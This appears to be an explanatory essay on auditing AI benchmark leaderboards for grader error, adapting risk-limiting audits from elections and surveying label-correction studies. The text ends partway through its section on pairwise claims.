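# Re-grading a random sample of benchmark outputs to test whether a model leaderboard's order survives grader error

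## Leaderboards, grading errors and election audits

A leaderboard is a published table that ranks AI models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Some of the grades behind those scores are wrong, and when two models have similar scores, a few wrong grades can decide which one ranks higher. Re-grading everything more carefully would settle the order, but careful grading is slow and expensive, which is usually why the maintainers chose a quick grader.

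Election officials face a similar problem. Vote-counting machines make mistakes, and a full hand count is too expensive to justify for most contests. Since 2008, statisticians have developed risk-limiting audits to address this. Officials read a random sample of paper ballots by hand and keep sampling until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot. The same mathematics applies to leaderboards with little change, but benchmarks often lack an authoritative record of correct grades comparable to paper ballots.

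### From items to an order

Leaderboard maintainers give every model the same items. An item is one question or task, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software bug to fix. The model's output is whatever it produces for that item, such as the letter of an answer choice, an essay, a program, or the log of a long session with software tools. A grader then gives each output a grade, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

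Benchmarks commonly use four kinds of grader. The simplest is an answer key, a list of correct answers that a script compares with the model's. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that mistakes in keys persist because maintainers freeze the key at release and later benchmarks copy it. For code, maintainers mostly use unit tests, short programs that run the model's code and check the results. Faulty code can pass if there are too few tests. For open-ended answers, a second AI model, called a judge model, reads the output and decides whether it is acceptable. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judge models agreed with human raters on chat answers more than 80% of the time, which still leaves many grades in dispute. Sometimes people do the grading, either hired experts or, on the site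 Chatbot Arena, visitors who vote for the answer they prefer.

The recorded grade is the grade used to produce the published table. The maintainers average each model's recorded grades and sort the models by that average. The gap between two models is the difference between their averages, as a fraction of all items.

Suppose a grader scores two models, P and Q, on a benchmark of 500 items. It marks only P right on 40 items, marks only Q right on 30, and gives both models the same grade on the other 430. P therefore leads by 10 items, a gap of 0.02. If the grader marks both models right on 300 of those 430 items, the leaderboard shows P at 68% and Q at 66%.

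### Wrong grades and other items

There are two quite separate reasons to doubt that P is better than Q.

Grader error is one reason a leaderboard's order may be wrong. Suppose model P alone got 40 items right and model Q alone got 30. If a careful examiner found that P's output was wrong on 11 of its 40 items, P would have 29 left to Q's 30, and the order would reverse.

The other is item-sampling uncertainty, which arises because the 500 items are only some of those that the benchmark's makers could have asked. Even if every grade is correct, Q might have led on a different 500 items. If the two models were equally good, and each item that separates them was equally likely to favor either one, P would still win 40 or more of the 70 about one time in seven.

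Grader error and item-sampling uncertainty need different remedies. Re-grading all 500 items perfectly would remove grader error but leave the one-in-seven figure roughly where it was, and any change would come only from the changed counts. Writing thousands of new items would reduce item-sampling uncertainty but would not correct a grader's preference for P's style of answer. A re-grading audit addresses only grader error. It tests the claim, here called a pairwise claim, that P would outscore Q on these items if someone re-graded every output.

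Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, make the same distinction in another field. They audit the species labels on wildlife records from Kenya, on which conservation payments depend. They want the corrected score of the dataset that a project submitted, not an estimate for a wider population of records, which would not affect the payment.

Re-grading cannot settle some other doubts about a leaderboard. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines whether published margins would survive if providers had privately tested several models and shown only the best. Hardware can also affect rankings. In *GateAudit*, Panda (2026) ran four versions of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) on the same 18 tasks. The version that won on one kind of graphics processor solved 7 tasks there, but it solved only 4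 on another kind and lost. An auditor who re-grades stored outputs cannot detect such an effect, because the auditor does not run the models again.

### How officials audit an election

A scanner reads each voter's paper ballot and saves a record of what it read, and a computer adds up the records and reports a winner. Before the result becomes final, officials choose ballots at random, usually by rolling dice in public to start a random-number generator, so that nobody can predict or control the choice. People then read the chosen ballots. In Colorado, according to Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026), a board of one Democrat and one Republican in each county enters its reading into software that compares it with the scanner's. If the discrepancies could affect the margin of victory, the state orders another round, and the audit can expand to a full recount.

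This is a comparison audit, because officials compare each hand reading with the machine's record of the same ballot. In a polling audit, they use only the hand readings in the sample and ignore the machine's record of individual ballots. For a contest with 64,000 ballots, a margin of 8% and a risk limit of 10%, a comparison audit needs about 80 ballots on average and a polling audit about 700. Smaller margins require larger samples. In a county with 4,000 ballots, a comparison audit takes about 300 of them when the margin is 2% and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. P and Q are also two points apart and have only 500 items between them, so an audit of their order needs a much larger share of the items than the tiny share of ballots that is enough in a large state.

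Officials fix the risk limit before the audit. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) defines it as the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct the outcome if the outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 5%, if the machines have named the wrong winner, there is at least a 95% chance that officials will carry on to a full hand count and correct the result. This does not mean that the declared winner has a 5% chance of being the wrong one. If the machines named the right winner, the audit can at worst waste labour on a full hand count that confirms the result. After each batch, officials judge whether the evidence is strong enough to stop, using a statistical test that allows repeated looks at the data.

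"Outcome" here means who won. The audit does not try to establish exact tallies, which Stark calls "practically impossible to get exactly right". Colorado law similarly defines an incorrect outcome as one inconsistent with what a full recount would produce (FindLaw, *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits*). Officials can therefore find mistakes in the sample and still confirm the winner. Likewise, if a full re-grade of the leaderboard would give P 38 solo successes and Q 31, the claim that P leads is true even if both published scores are wrong.

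In a comparison audit, auditors look for overstatement, the amount by which the recorded grades on an item favour the higher-ranked model, P, over the lower-ranked model, Q, more than the re-grades do. If P was recorded as right and Q as wrong, but both are re-graded as wrong, the overstatement on that item is 1. An error that hurt P counts as negative overstatement.

### Pilots, statutes and the limits states choose

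Stark began publishing these methods in 2008. Pilots followed, some with federal grants that began in 2011, and by 2022 Stark counted them in roughly a dozen US states and in Denmark. Colorado was the first state to make comparison audits routine. According to Verified Voting, which tracks election technology and law, a statute required every county to take part from the November 2017 election onward and to finish before the results became final. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that the state has audited every election since, and lists the 20 digits that officials rolled to start that year's draw.

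The risk limit is a policy choice, and a lower limit requires checking more ballots. An early Colorado audit used 9%. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) now cap the limit for comparison audits at 5% in statewide contests and 10% in countywide ones. The office chose 3% for 2025, according to its *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election*. Other states can choose different limits, since the country has no national auditing standard, as the federal Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes.

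More states now require risk-limiting audits. An older list from the Brennan Center, a policy institute, includes five states where they are mandatory: Colorado, Georgia, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026), current to June 2026, adds Maryland and Texas, which makes seven. Connecticut is running a pilot and will require the audits from 2027. Eight more states allow them, pilot them or conduct them without a statutory duty, which brings the total to 16. Maryland's earlier manual audit could not limit risk because the law barred it from having any effect on certified results. Maryland General Assembly's *Ch. 321* (2025) removed that provision and put a risk-limiting audit in its place.

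Texas held its first mandatory audit in November 2026, on a US Senate race with a margin of about 12 percentage points. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to pick the ballots, and that critics immediately called for a full hand count. One of them, the former television correspondent Lara Logan, objected that the audit "only looks at a fraction of the votes". That objection is weak, because a 12-point margin is hard to overturn without errors common enough for a modest sample to find, and officials can still do a full count if the sample doesn't support the result. Logan also wanted officials to check whether the voters were citizens. She is right that a risk-limiting audit doesn't check this, since it takes the set of valid ballots as given. A re-grading audit likewise takes the benchmark's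 items as given and doesn't test whether they were worth asking.

### The correspondence

| In an election | On a leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Paper ballot | Item, with the models' stored outputs |
| Candidate | Model |
| Machine's record of a ballot | Recorded grades on an item |
| Hand reading of a sampled ballot | Re-grade: an auditor's grade for the same stored output, by a more trusted procedure |
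| Margin of victory | Gap |
| Full hand count | Full re-grade: re-grading every output, which replaces the recorded result |

Benchmark items differ a little from ballots. In most elections a ballot counts for one candidate, but P and Q can both be right or both be wrong on the same item. Approval voting, in which a voter may mark any number of candidates, is closer, and the election audit methods already cover it.

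Leaderboards are easier to audit than elections in one respect. Some election offices shuffle paper ballots to protect the secret ballot, so nobody can match a ballot with the machine's record of it. This rules out a comparison audit, the kind that takes less work. Leaderboard maintainers have no such reason to separate an output from its recorded grade, and if they have kept both, they can run a comparison audit.

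### Who has tried this on AI benchmarks

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a risk-limiting audit in which people re-grade a random sample of an existing leaderboard's outputs. Such audits are well established in elections, and applying them to re-grades is an extrapolation, though there is closely related recent work.

Panda's GateAudit uses Stark's election framework to find the winner among several AI agents without running all of them in full. A provisional grade that takes little computing corresponds to the voting machine's record. In the test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, this grade came from cutting each agent's logged run short after 40 steps, and the complete run corresponded to the hand reading of ballots. With 12 agents and a risk limit of 5%, the method needed about 38% of the complete results. This saves computing time but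 does not check whether the final grader was right.

Panda's experiment on EvalPlus, a pair of coding benchmarks, comes closer to a re-grade. The provisional grade comes from a small set of unit tests, and the trusted grade comes from a larger set that includes the small one, so the trusted grade is a stricter check of the same kind of answer. With 12 models, the method checked about 13% of the grades on one benchmark and 20% on the other. Over 200 simulated audits of each, it picked the wrong winner once. But much of the saving comes from knowing in advance that extra tests can only turn a pass into a fail, whereas human re-graders can change a grade in either direction. Panda reports that without such knowledge, classical comparison audits used 84% to 99% of all the results on SWE-bench when margins were tight.

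A second line of work uses human graders, but with a different goal. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) have human experts label a random sample of outputs graded by a judge model, then calculate the range of ranks each agent could hold. They tested the method on four agents with partly synthetic data. The standard correction, which assumes that the judge errs at the same rates for every agent, failed to recover the true order in all 250 repetitions. With random human labels, the bias in each agent's estimated success rate stayed below 0.003. However, their guarantee for auditors who may stop at any time covers tasks drawn independently from a large supply. They expressly exclude sampling without replacement from a small benchmark, which is the usual situation on a leaderboard.

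*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with judge models that were biased, shared errors, or were all reversed on about 8% of the cases. The guarantee held each time because it depends on randomly choosing what people check. Bad judges affect only how many human labels the method needs. Lin and colleagues get a similar guarantee for a fixed dataset. They needed a median of 603 expert checks among 33,403 labels to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method.

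All three methods estimate a quantity to a chosen precision, whereas a risk-limiting audit tests a yes-or-no claim about order and requires a full re-grade if the claim is not confirmed. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes a simpler hand review, in which reviewers read every suspicious output from two models and then a random 20 of each model's 60-odd remaining outputs. At least one reviewer could not classify two outputs per model.

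## How grading errors change a ranking, and how often they have

A leaderboard can contain many wrong grades and still rank its models correctly, because errors that lower every model's score by the same number of points don't change the gaps between them. P's lead over Q changes only when errors favour one model more than the other. How this happens depends on the grader. A wrong answer key affects every model that attempts the item, while a judge model makes mistakes on individual outputs.

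### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the key to a multiple-choice item is B and the correct answer is C. A script marks a model right if it answered B. Once someone corrects the key, the effect on P's lead depends on what both models answered:

| P's answer | Q's answer | P's lead on this item, recorded | P's lead, corrected | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
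| B | D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | C | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | C | 1 | −1 | 2 |

If P and Q gave the same answer, correcting the key affects both scores equally and the gap between them doesn't change. The gap changes most, by two items, when one model matched the wrong key and the other gave the correct answer.

P alone was marked correct on 40 items, and Q alone on 30. Five items like the one in the last row would erase P's lead, and six would reverse it. On a multiple-choice benchmark, errors in the 300 items marked correct for both models cannot change the gap, because both models gave the same letter. Errors in the 130 items marked wrong for both can change it, since one model may have given the correct answer.

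Such double swings have occurred in text-to-SQL benchmarks, where a model turns a question into a database query and a script compares its result with that of a human annotator's query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) corrected a sample of items from BIRD, a popular benchmark of this kind. Some of the annotators' queries lacked the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a database from counting the same entry twice. On two of those items, the agent SFT CodeS-15B also left the keyword out, so the script marked it right. The agent CHESS counted correctly, but the script marked it wrong. Correcting the annotators' two queries reversed all four grades, which moved the gap between the agents by four items.

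### When a judge model is wrong

Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right outputs that the judge marks right. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it marks right. "Right" here means right according to the more trusted re-grade. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, its expected score is:

measured score = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

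If the judge has the same two rates for P and Q, subtracting one score from the other gives:

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

Suppose the true accuracies are 70% for P and 68% for Q, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 for both. The expected scores are 68.0% and 66.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, but P stays ahead. P's expected score is higher under any judge that has the same error rates for both models and passes right outputs more often than wrong ones.

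The judge may also be more lenient on Q's wrong answers, perhaps because Q writes more confidently. If its FPR is 0.15 for Q and still 0.05 for P, P's score stays at 68.0%, but Q's becomes 0.95 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.32, or 69.4%, and Q takes the lead. On 500 items, Q has 160 wrong outputs, and the judge passes 24 of them instead of 8. An FPR of about 0.106 for Q would be enough to produce a tie. This difference in leniency is hard to detect from the judge's overall accuracy, which is still about 93% across all outputs.

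Equal error rates preserve the order on average, but chance can still change it. If a judge errs independently on 5% of each model's 500 outputs, its errors typically move P's lead by about 7 items in either direction. The expected lead is only 9 items, so Q would tie or overtake P by chance about one time in ten.

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both a judge's errors and their effect on a ranking. The benchmark tests whether image generators get facts right, such as how a lens bends light, and a judge model (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) answers a checklist of questions about each image. On 480 images, the judge's answers matched human answers 94.5% of the time, but it missed about 20% of the failures that people found, an FPR of about 0.20. The other published figures imply a TPR of about 0.98. The judge tends to be too strict about text inside images and to overlook duplicated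 objects, so a generator that often draws things twice would probably have a higher FPR than its rivals.

People then corrected the judge's errors on 50 outputs from five generators. The second- and third-ranked generators swapped places, and the other three kept their ranks. This is close to a re-grading audit, since people checked existing outputs instead of producing new ones. The evidence is weak because there were only about ten outputs per generator, so one changed verdict can move a score by about ten points. Yu and colleagues also caution that the result does not show that judge errors are negligible on the full benchmark.

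Their repeat runs are more informative. Rerunning the same judge with the same settings on ten generators produced a ranking that differed from the original by the equivalent of four reversed pairs out of 45. Switching to a different judge model changed the ranking by the same amount. No generator moved more than two places, but some of the published order was evidently due to chance.

### The precedent in text retrieval

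Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this problem for decades. At TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, systems search the same documents for the same topics. A human assessor decides which documents are relevant to each topic, and those decisions determine every system's score. Assessors often disagree, so the top-ranked system might have been different if someone else had judged the documents.

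Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested this by having two more assessors judge a sample of documents for each topic, up to 200 that the first assessor had called relevant and 200 that the first had not. Voorhees then picked one assessor's judgments at random for each topic, ranked the systems, and repeated this with other random mixes. When at least one of two assessors called a document relevant, both did so only about 36% of the time. The systems' scores changed with the choice of assessor, but their order mostly stayed the same.

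Kendall's tau is the usual measure of agreement between two rankings. As TREC's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* explains, it counts the swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other and divides by the number possible. The result is scaled so that 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Voorhees's rankings had a tau of about 0.89, so about 5.5% of pairs changed order. In TREC's question-answering evaluation, rankings based on a single judge had an average tau of 0.956 with rankings based on adjudicated judgments.

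The rankings are probably this stable because a document gets the same relevance judgment whichever system found it. A strict assessor is strict with every system, so the systems' error rates are nearly equal.

The result mostly held when Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) re-judged a 2019 TREC collection that developers of neural search systems have used heavily, but there was an exception that matters for AI leaderboards. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, they report a tau of 0.897, even though agreement between assessors was only 15%, lower than in Voorhees's study. However, commercial language models, and search systems trained to imitate them, changed rank much more than the other systems and often fell. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned these systems, directly or indirectly, to the original assessors' opinions. The best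 systems now score between 0.78 and 0.80 on this collection, close to the score of about 0.81 that human assessors get when evaluated as if they were search systems, so there may be little left to gain except by matching one assessor's preferences.

Replacing the second assessor with a model gives mixed results. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, compared the order of 15 systems under human and model judgments. When systems were scored by the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, tau ranged from 0.79 to 0.87, or 11 to 7 reversed pairs out of 105. By Voorhees's rule of thumb, rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 are equivalent for practical purposes, and those below 0.8 differ noticeably. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports 0.90 to 0.93 with another judge on two collections, one of them also used in the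 earlier study. It uses different scoring measures, however, so the higher tau may not be due entirely to the judge.

The way a model judge is asked to grade also affects how well it reproduces the human ranking. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) found that asking a model to grade each document separately best preserved the human order of systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that model judges had difficulty putting the systems at the top of the table in the right order. These were "oracle" systems, which can draw on the human judgments themselves, and human judgments placed them above every system based on a language model.

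With 15 systems, a tau of 0.9 still allows about five reversed pairs, and these are likely to be the close ones that people argue about. A high tau for the whole table therefore cannot confirm that P beats Q.

### Rankings after researchers corrected the labels

The best-known study of wrong labels in AI benchmarks found many errors and almost no effect on rankings. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example in eight of the sets, and each one in a small random sample of flagged examples from the two largest. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A smaller expert review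 suggested that the true figure for ImageNet was nearer 20%. Correcting or removing the errors the researchers had found left the order of models largely unchanged, both among 34 models on ImageNet and among 13 on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set.

On the mislabelled images alone, however, NASNet ranked first of 34 models under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that larger models had learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes. But part of the reversal may come from how they found the errors. For ImageNet, their algorithm relied on the predictions of a ResNet-50, and an image entered this group only if people preferred the label the algorithm had proposed. That gives an advantage to networks similar to ResNet-50, which itself rose to second.

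Such errors made up about 3% of the images in the full comparison, too few to change the order. When the researchers raised the share to 9% by removing correctly labelled images, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

Benchmark makers sometimes unintentionally raise the share of errors in the same way. To keep a test difficult, they retain the images that current models get wrong, but a model is also marked wrong when it correctly classifies a mislabelled image. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect with a full human relabelling of ImageNet's validation set. The labels were wrong for 11.1% of all images and for 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed.

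ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built by such a filter, and about half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of the images in that half had no correct label among the accepted answers. The effect on scores depends on how one corrects the labels. Adding the correct classes while still accepting the old label raised the score of the best of 103 classifiers from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the classes that people found in each image raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. Besides correcting labels, this stricter method drops the 13% of images that contain no ImageNet class.

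The order changed much less than one might expect from this error rate. Under the strict method, tau was 0.93 and no top-ten model moved more than two places. The 103 classifiers form 5,253 pairs, so a tau of 0.93 still means that about 180 pairs switched order.

The clearest example of grading errors changing a ranking comes from text-to-SQL. Jin and Zhu drew 100 items at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, whose answers are public, and found that 48 needed correction. They then ran 16 agents on the original and corrected versions. Agents moved five places on average, and at most nine in either direction. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. The original leader fell to seventh. GSR fell from fourth to 13th although its score rose slightly, because its rivals had lost far more credit to errors in the original answer keys.

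Ranking 16 agents on only 100 items could change their order even without corrections, so Jin and Zhu checked for this. They used Spearman's coefficient, another measure of agreement between rankings, on which 1 again means identical. The ranking on the 100 items before correction had a coefficient of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the same items after correction. Most of the change in order therefore seems to come from the corrections.

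Not all of the change comes from re-grading, because the researchers also rewrote the question on 19 items and the background information on 17, and the agents produced new outputs. Of the two agents they analysed in detail, CHESS gained a net 11 marks on items where only the key changed, and SFT CodeS-15B gained 3. SFT CodeS-15B's score still fell from 56% to 52%, because it lost 10 marks and gained only 3 on items where both the question and the key changed. Re-grading the stored outputs might have moved the agents less.

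Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, calculated how large a score gap on the same benchmark must be to withstand its errors. They checked 200 random items by hand and found 68 wrong keys, 47 of which remained in the revised version that BIRD's maintainers published in November 2025. To estimate the error rate for the whole revised set, they used a program that compares each key with queries from several AI models. It flagged 37.2% of the items. On the hand-checked sample, it had caught 86% of the real errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound items. Solving the judge formula for the true error rate gives (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09), or about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%.

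The conversion from error rate to score gap assumes that each flawed item changes the gap by two items, the maximum possible, in a random direction. With 564 flawed items out of 1,534, the standard deviation of the gap is 2 × √564 / 1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.645, for one-sided 95% confidence, gives 5.09 points. The leading system was ahead of each of the next 20 by less than that.

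This threshold is conservative about the size of each error, since many flawed items will not change the gap between a given pair of systems. It is less conservative about direction, because errors that consistently favour one system add up instead of cancelling, and a gap of more than 5.09 points could then be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues also found that the development ranking matches the ranking on BIRD's hidden test set better than their model of the errors predicts (a tau of 0.66 against 0.41). They suggest that both sets contain similar mistakes, but acknowledge that their model may exaggerate the uncertainty, in which case 5.09 points is too strict.

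By the same calculation, ten flawed items on a 500-item benchmark are enough to leave a two-point gap between P and Q unresolved.

### Rankings after researchers deleted items

Correcting a key takes expertise, so some researchers remove suspect items instead. Unlike correction, removal can change the order of P and Q even when the grader marked every deleted item correctly. Only the 70 items that separate the two models contribute to P's lead. If an auditor deleted 20 of P's solo successes and 9 of Q's, Q would lead by 21 to 20. The new table would show who leads on the remaining items, but the pairwise claim concerns all 500.

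*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes the largest audit of this kind. An AI agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken software environments and faulty grading, and flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73%. On a sample of 25 from SWE-bench Verified, they fully agreed with 92%. OpenAI has stopped using that benchmark internally because of unreliable grading.

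The researchers then recomputed two public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but others moved by up to eight when the researchers removed every task with a major or minor flag. When they removed only tasks with major flags, most moves were two places or fewer. A system called Warp, originally 11th, rose to fourth under the broad filter and fell to 15th under the narrow one. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, the leader stayed first under both filters, but under the broad one the fifth-placed system fell to 12th and the 11th rose to fourth.

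Very small differences in score can cause large moves in rank. Before any deletion, fourth and 15th place on SWE-bench Verified were 2.6 points apart, or 13 of the 500 tasks. After the broad filter, the systems in those places were within 0.8 points of one another. Warp's two new positions are therefore better evidence of a near tie in the middle of the table than of where Warp should rank.

### Why some orders hold

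How much the rankings changed depended more on how unevenly corrections shifted the models' scores, relative to the gaps between them, than on the share of wrong labels alone. That share was 32% on half of ImageNet-Hard, where the top models barely changed rank, and 48% in the BIRD sample, where they changed rank widely. On BIRD, CHESS gained 19 points and SFT CodeS-15B lost 4, although only 6 points had separated them. That 23-point difference was enough to rearrange most of the table. On ImageNet-Hard, strict correction gave the best classifier one extra point. Guo's 103 classifiers also range from conventional image networks to models pretrained on billions of images, so many pairs were probably too far apart for corrections to reorder them.

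Grading errors affect models unevenly when something connects the errors to a particular model, such as a resemblance between the model and its grader. SFT CodeS-15B left out the same keyword as BIRD's annotators, and Parry and colleagues suspect that some search systems have learned the opinions of one set of assessors. This is a particular concern at the top of a leaderboard, where developers have had the most reason to tune their models to the recorded grades and the gaps between models are often small.

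An auditor therefore can't tell from a benchmark's published error rate whether two closely ranked models are in the right order. A 2% error rate in P and Q's benchmark means that ten items have wrong keys. Correcting those keys could leave P's lead at 10, widen it to 30, or put Q ahead by 10.

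## Turning a ranking into claims that can be tested

To test whether a leaderboard ranks models correctly by accuracy, an auditor must break the ranking into separate claims, one for each pair of models whose order matters. Each claim can be restated to say that the average of a list of numbers is greater than one half, which is what the tests that election officials use can check.

### Accuracy as approval voting

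Ranking models by accuracy works like an approval election, where voters can mark several candidates and the candidate with the most marks wins. Each item is a ballot with a mark for every model whose answer the grader accepted. Model P, with 68% of 500 items graded correct, has 340 marks, and model Q has 330.

Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, turns each ballot into a number whose average shows who won. For P and Q, with grades of 1 or 0, the number for one item is:

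A = (grade of P − grade of Q + 1) / 2

A is 1 if only P is right, 0 if only Q is right, and 1/2 if both have the same grade. Averaging over all the items gives:

mean of A = (accuracy of P − accuracy of Q + 1) / 2

The mean is greater than 1/2 exactly when P's accuracy is higher than Q's. On the recorded grades there are 40 ones, 30 zeros and 430 halves, which add up to 255, so the mean is 0.51. Doubling the mean and subtracting 1 recovers the gap of 0.02.

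The pairwise claim is that P leads, meaning that the same average exceeds 1/2 when computed from re-grades of all the items. The auditor has re-grades only for the sampled items. If 11 of P's 40 solo successes were wrong, as in the earlier example, the total would fall to 249.5 and the mean to 0.499, and the claim would be false. It would also be false if the models tied, because the mean would be exactly 1/2.

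Older polling audits looked only at ballots that showed a preference between the two candidates. Giving the remaining ballots a score of 1/2 keeps all the ballots on one list, so auditors can use tests designed for sampling without replacement from a finite list. Stark notes that the same score works in both approval elections and ordinary ones.

### Partial credit and weighted averages

Some graders award points. If grades run from 0 to 10, the auditor replaces the 1 in the formula with the maximum grade and the 2 with twice the maximum:

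A = (grade of P − grade of Q + 10) / 20

If P gets 7 points on an item and Q gets 4, the item scores 0.65. Stark derived this version for elections in which voters give candidates points.

Weighted averages take one more step. Suppose that 400 of the 500 items test coding and 100 test mathematics, and that the leaderboard averages the two category scores. One mathematics item then counts as much as four coding items. Blom, Budurushi and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections*, give a general recipe for claims of this type. The auditor writes the claim as a weighted sum that must be greater than zero, finds the lowest value that a single ballot can contribute, and then shifts and rescales so that no score is negative and the dividing line falls at 1/2. Here the recipe gives these scores:

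| | Only P right | Same grade | Only Q right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics item | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coding item | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The average over all 500 items is greater than 1/2 exactly when P has the higher weighted score. The method also works for claims that compare one model with a fixed number, such as a limit on its rate of unsafe answers.

### Ratings fitted to pairwise votes

The recipe needs a score that is a sum over items. The ratings on sites like Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, are not sums of this kind. Software fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating such that the chance of P beating Q is:

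e^(rating of P) / (e^(rating of P) + e^(rating of Q))

The software fits all the ratings together to all the votes, so changing a vote between Q and a third model, R, alters Q's rating and can lift Q above P even if no vote between P and Q changes. In general, we cannot assign each vote a fixed number so that the average exceeds 1/2 exactly when P has the higher rating. The exception is when every pair of models meets equally often, because the fitted order is then the order of total wins, which is a sum over votes. But sites add models over time and choose pairs unevenly.

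Votes may not imply an order, because visitors might usually prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) excludes such votes from its ranking method for this reason. Accuracies cannot form such a cycle, because they are numbers on a single scale.

Two studies suggest that fitted ratings should be interpreted with caution. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 comparisons among 52 models in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* and found that nearly two thirds of the decisive votes cancel out.

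For such a site, an auditor can still test the narrower claim that P won more of its direct contests with Q than it lost. A win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. Confirming this claim would not confirm the published ratings, which also depend on every other contest.

### How many claims a statement needs

Most statements about a leaderboard involve more than two models. Each one breaks down into pairwise claims, all of which must be true:

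| Statement about M models | Pairwise claims | With 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| One named model is first | M − 1 | 19 |
| These k models are the top k | k(M − k) | 51 for k = 3 |
| The whole order is right | M − 1 | 19 |

To test whether the leader is the true winner, the auditor compares it with each of the other models. To test a top-k set, the auditor compares every model in the set with every model outside it. When k is 3, comparing only the third and fourth models would not be enough, since a re-grade might drop the first-placed model to fifth. To test the whole order, the auditor only needs to compare neighbouring pairs, because if the first model beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third.

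The number of claims is a poor guide to how much re-grading is needed. With 20 models, confirming the winner and confirming the whole order both take 19 claims, but most of the winner's rivals are well behind, whereas the whole order depends on the gaps between adjacent models, which are the smallest in the table. More claims don't require more sampled items either, because if the auditor re-grades every model's output on an item, that item provides a score for every pair. As Blom and colleagues explain, the auditor can drop a claim once the evidence has confirmed it and continue with the rest. The auditor can also stop re-grading a model's outputs once none of the remaining claims involve that model.

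Each of these three statements is true exactly when all of its claims are true. In instant-runoff voting, however, where officials eliminate candidates in rounds, auditors often test a set of claims that would guarantee the result but could be false even if the right candidate won.

### Confirming everything together

Testing many claims usually requires a stricter standard for each, because every test is another chance of a false positive. An audit that confirms a result only when every claim passes doesn't need that stricter standard.

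Suppose an auditor tests all 19 claims behind a winner, each with a 5% risk limit. If the named model isn't really first, at least one of the 19 claims is false. To confirm the wrong winner, the audit would have to pass that false claim along with all the others. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the false claim, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 19. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, write this as:

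P(all claims pass) ≤ smallest P(one claim passes) ≤ risk limit

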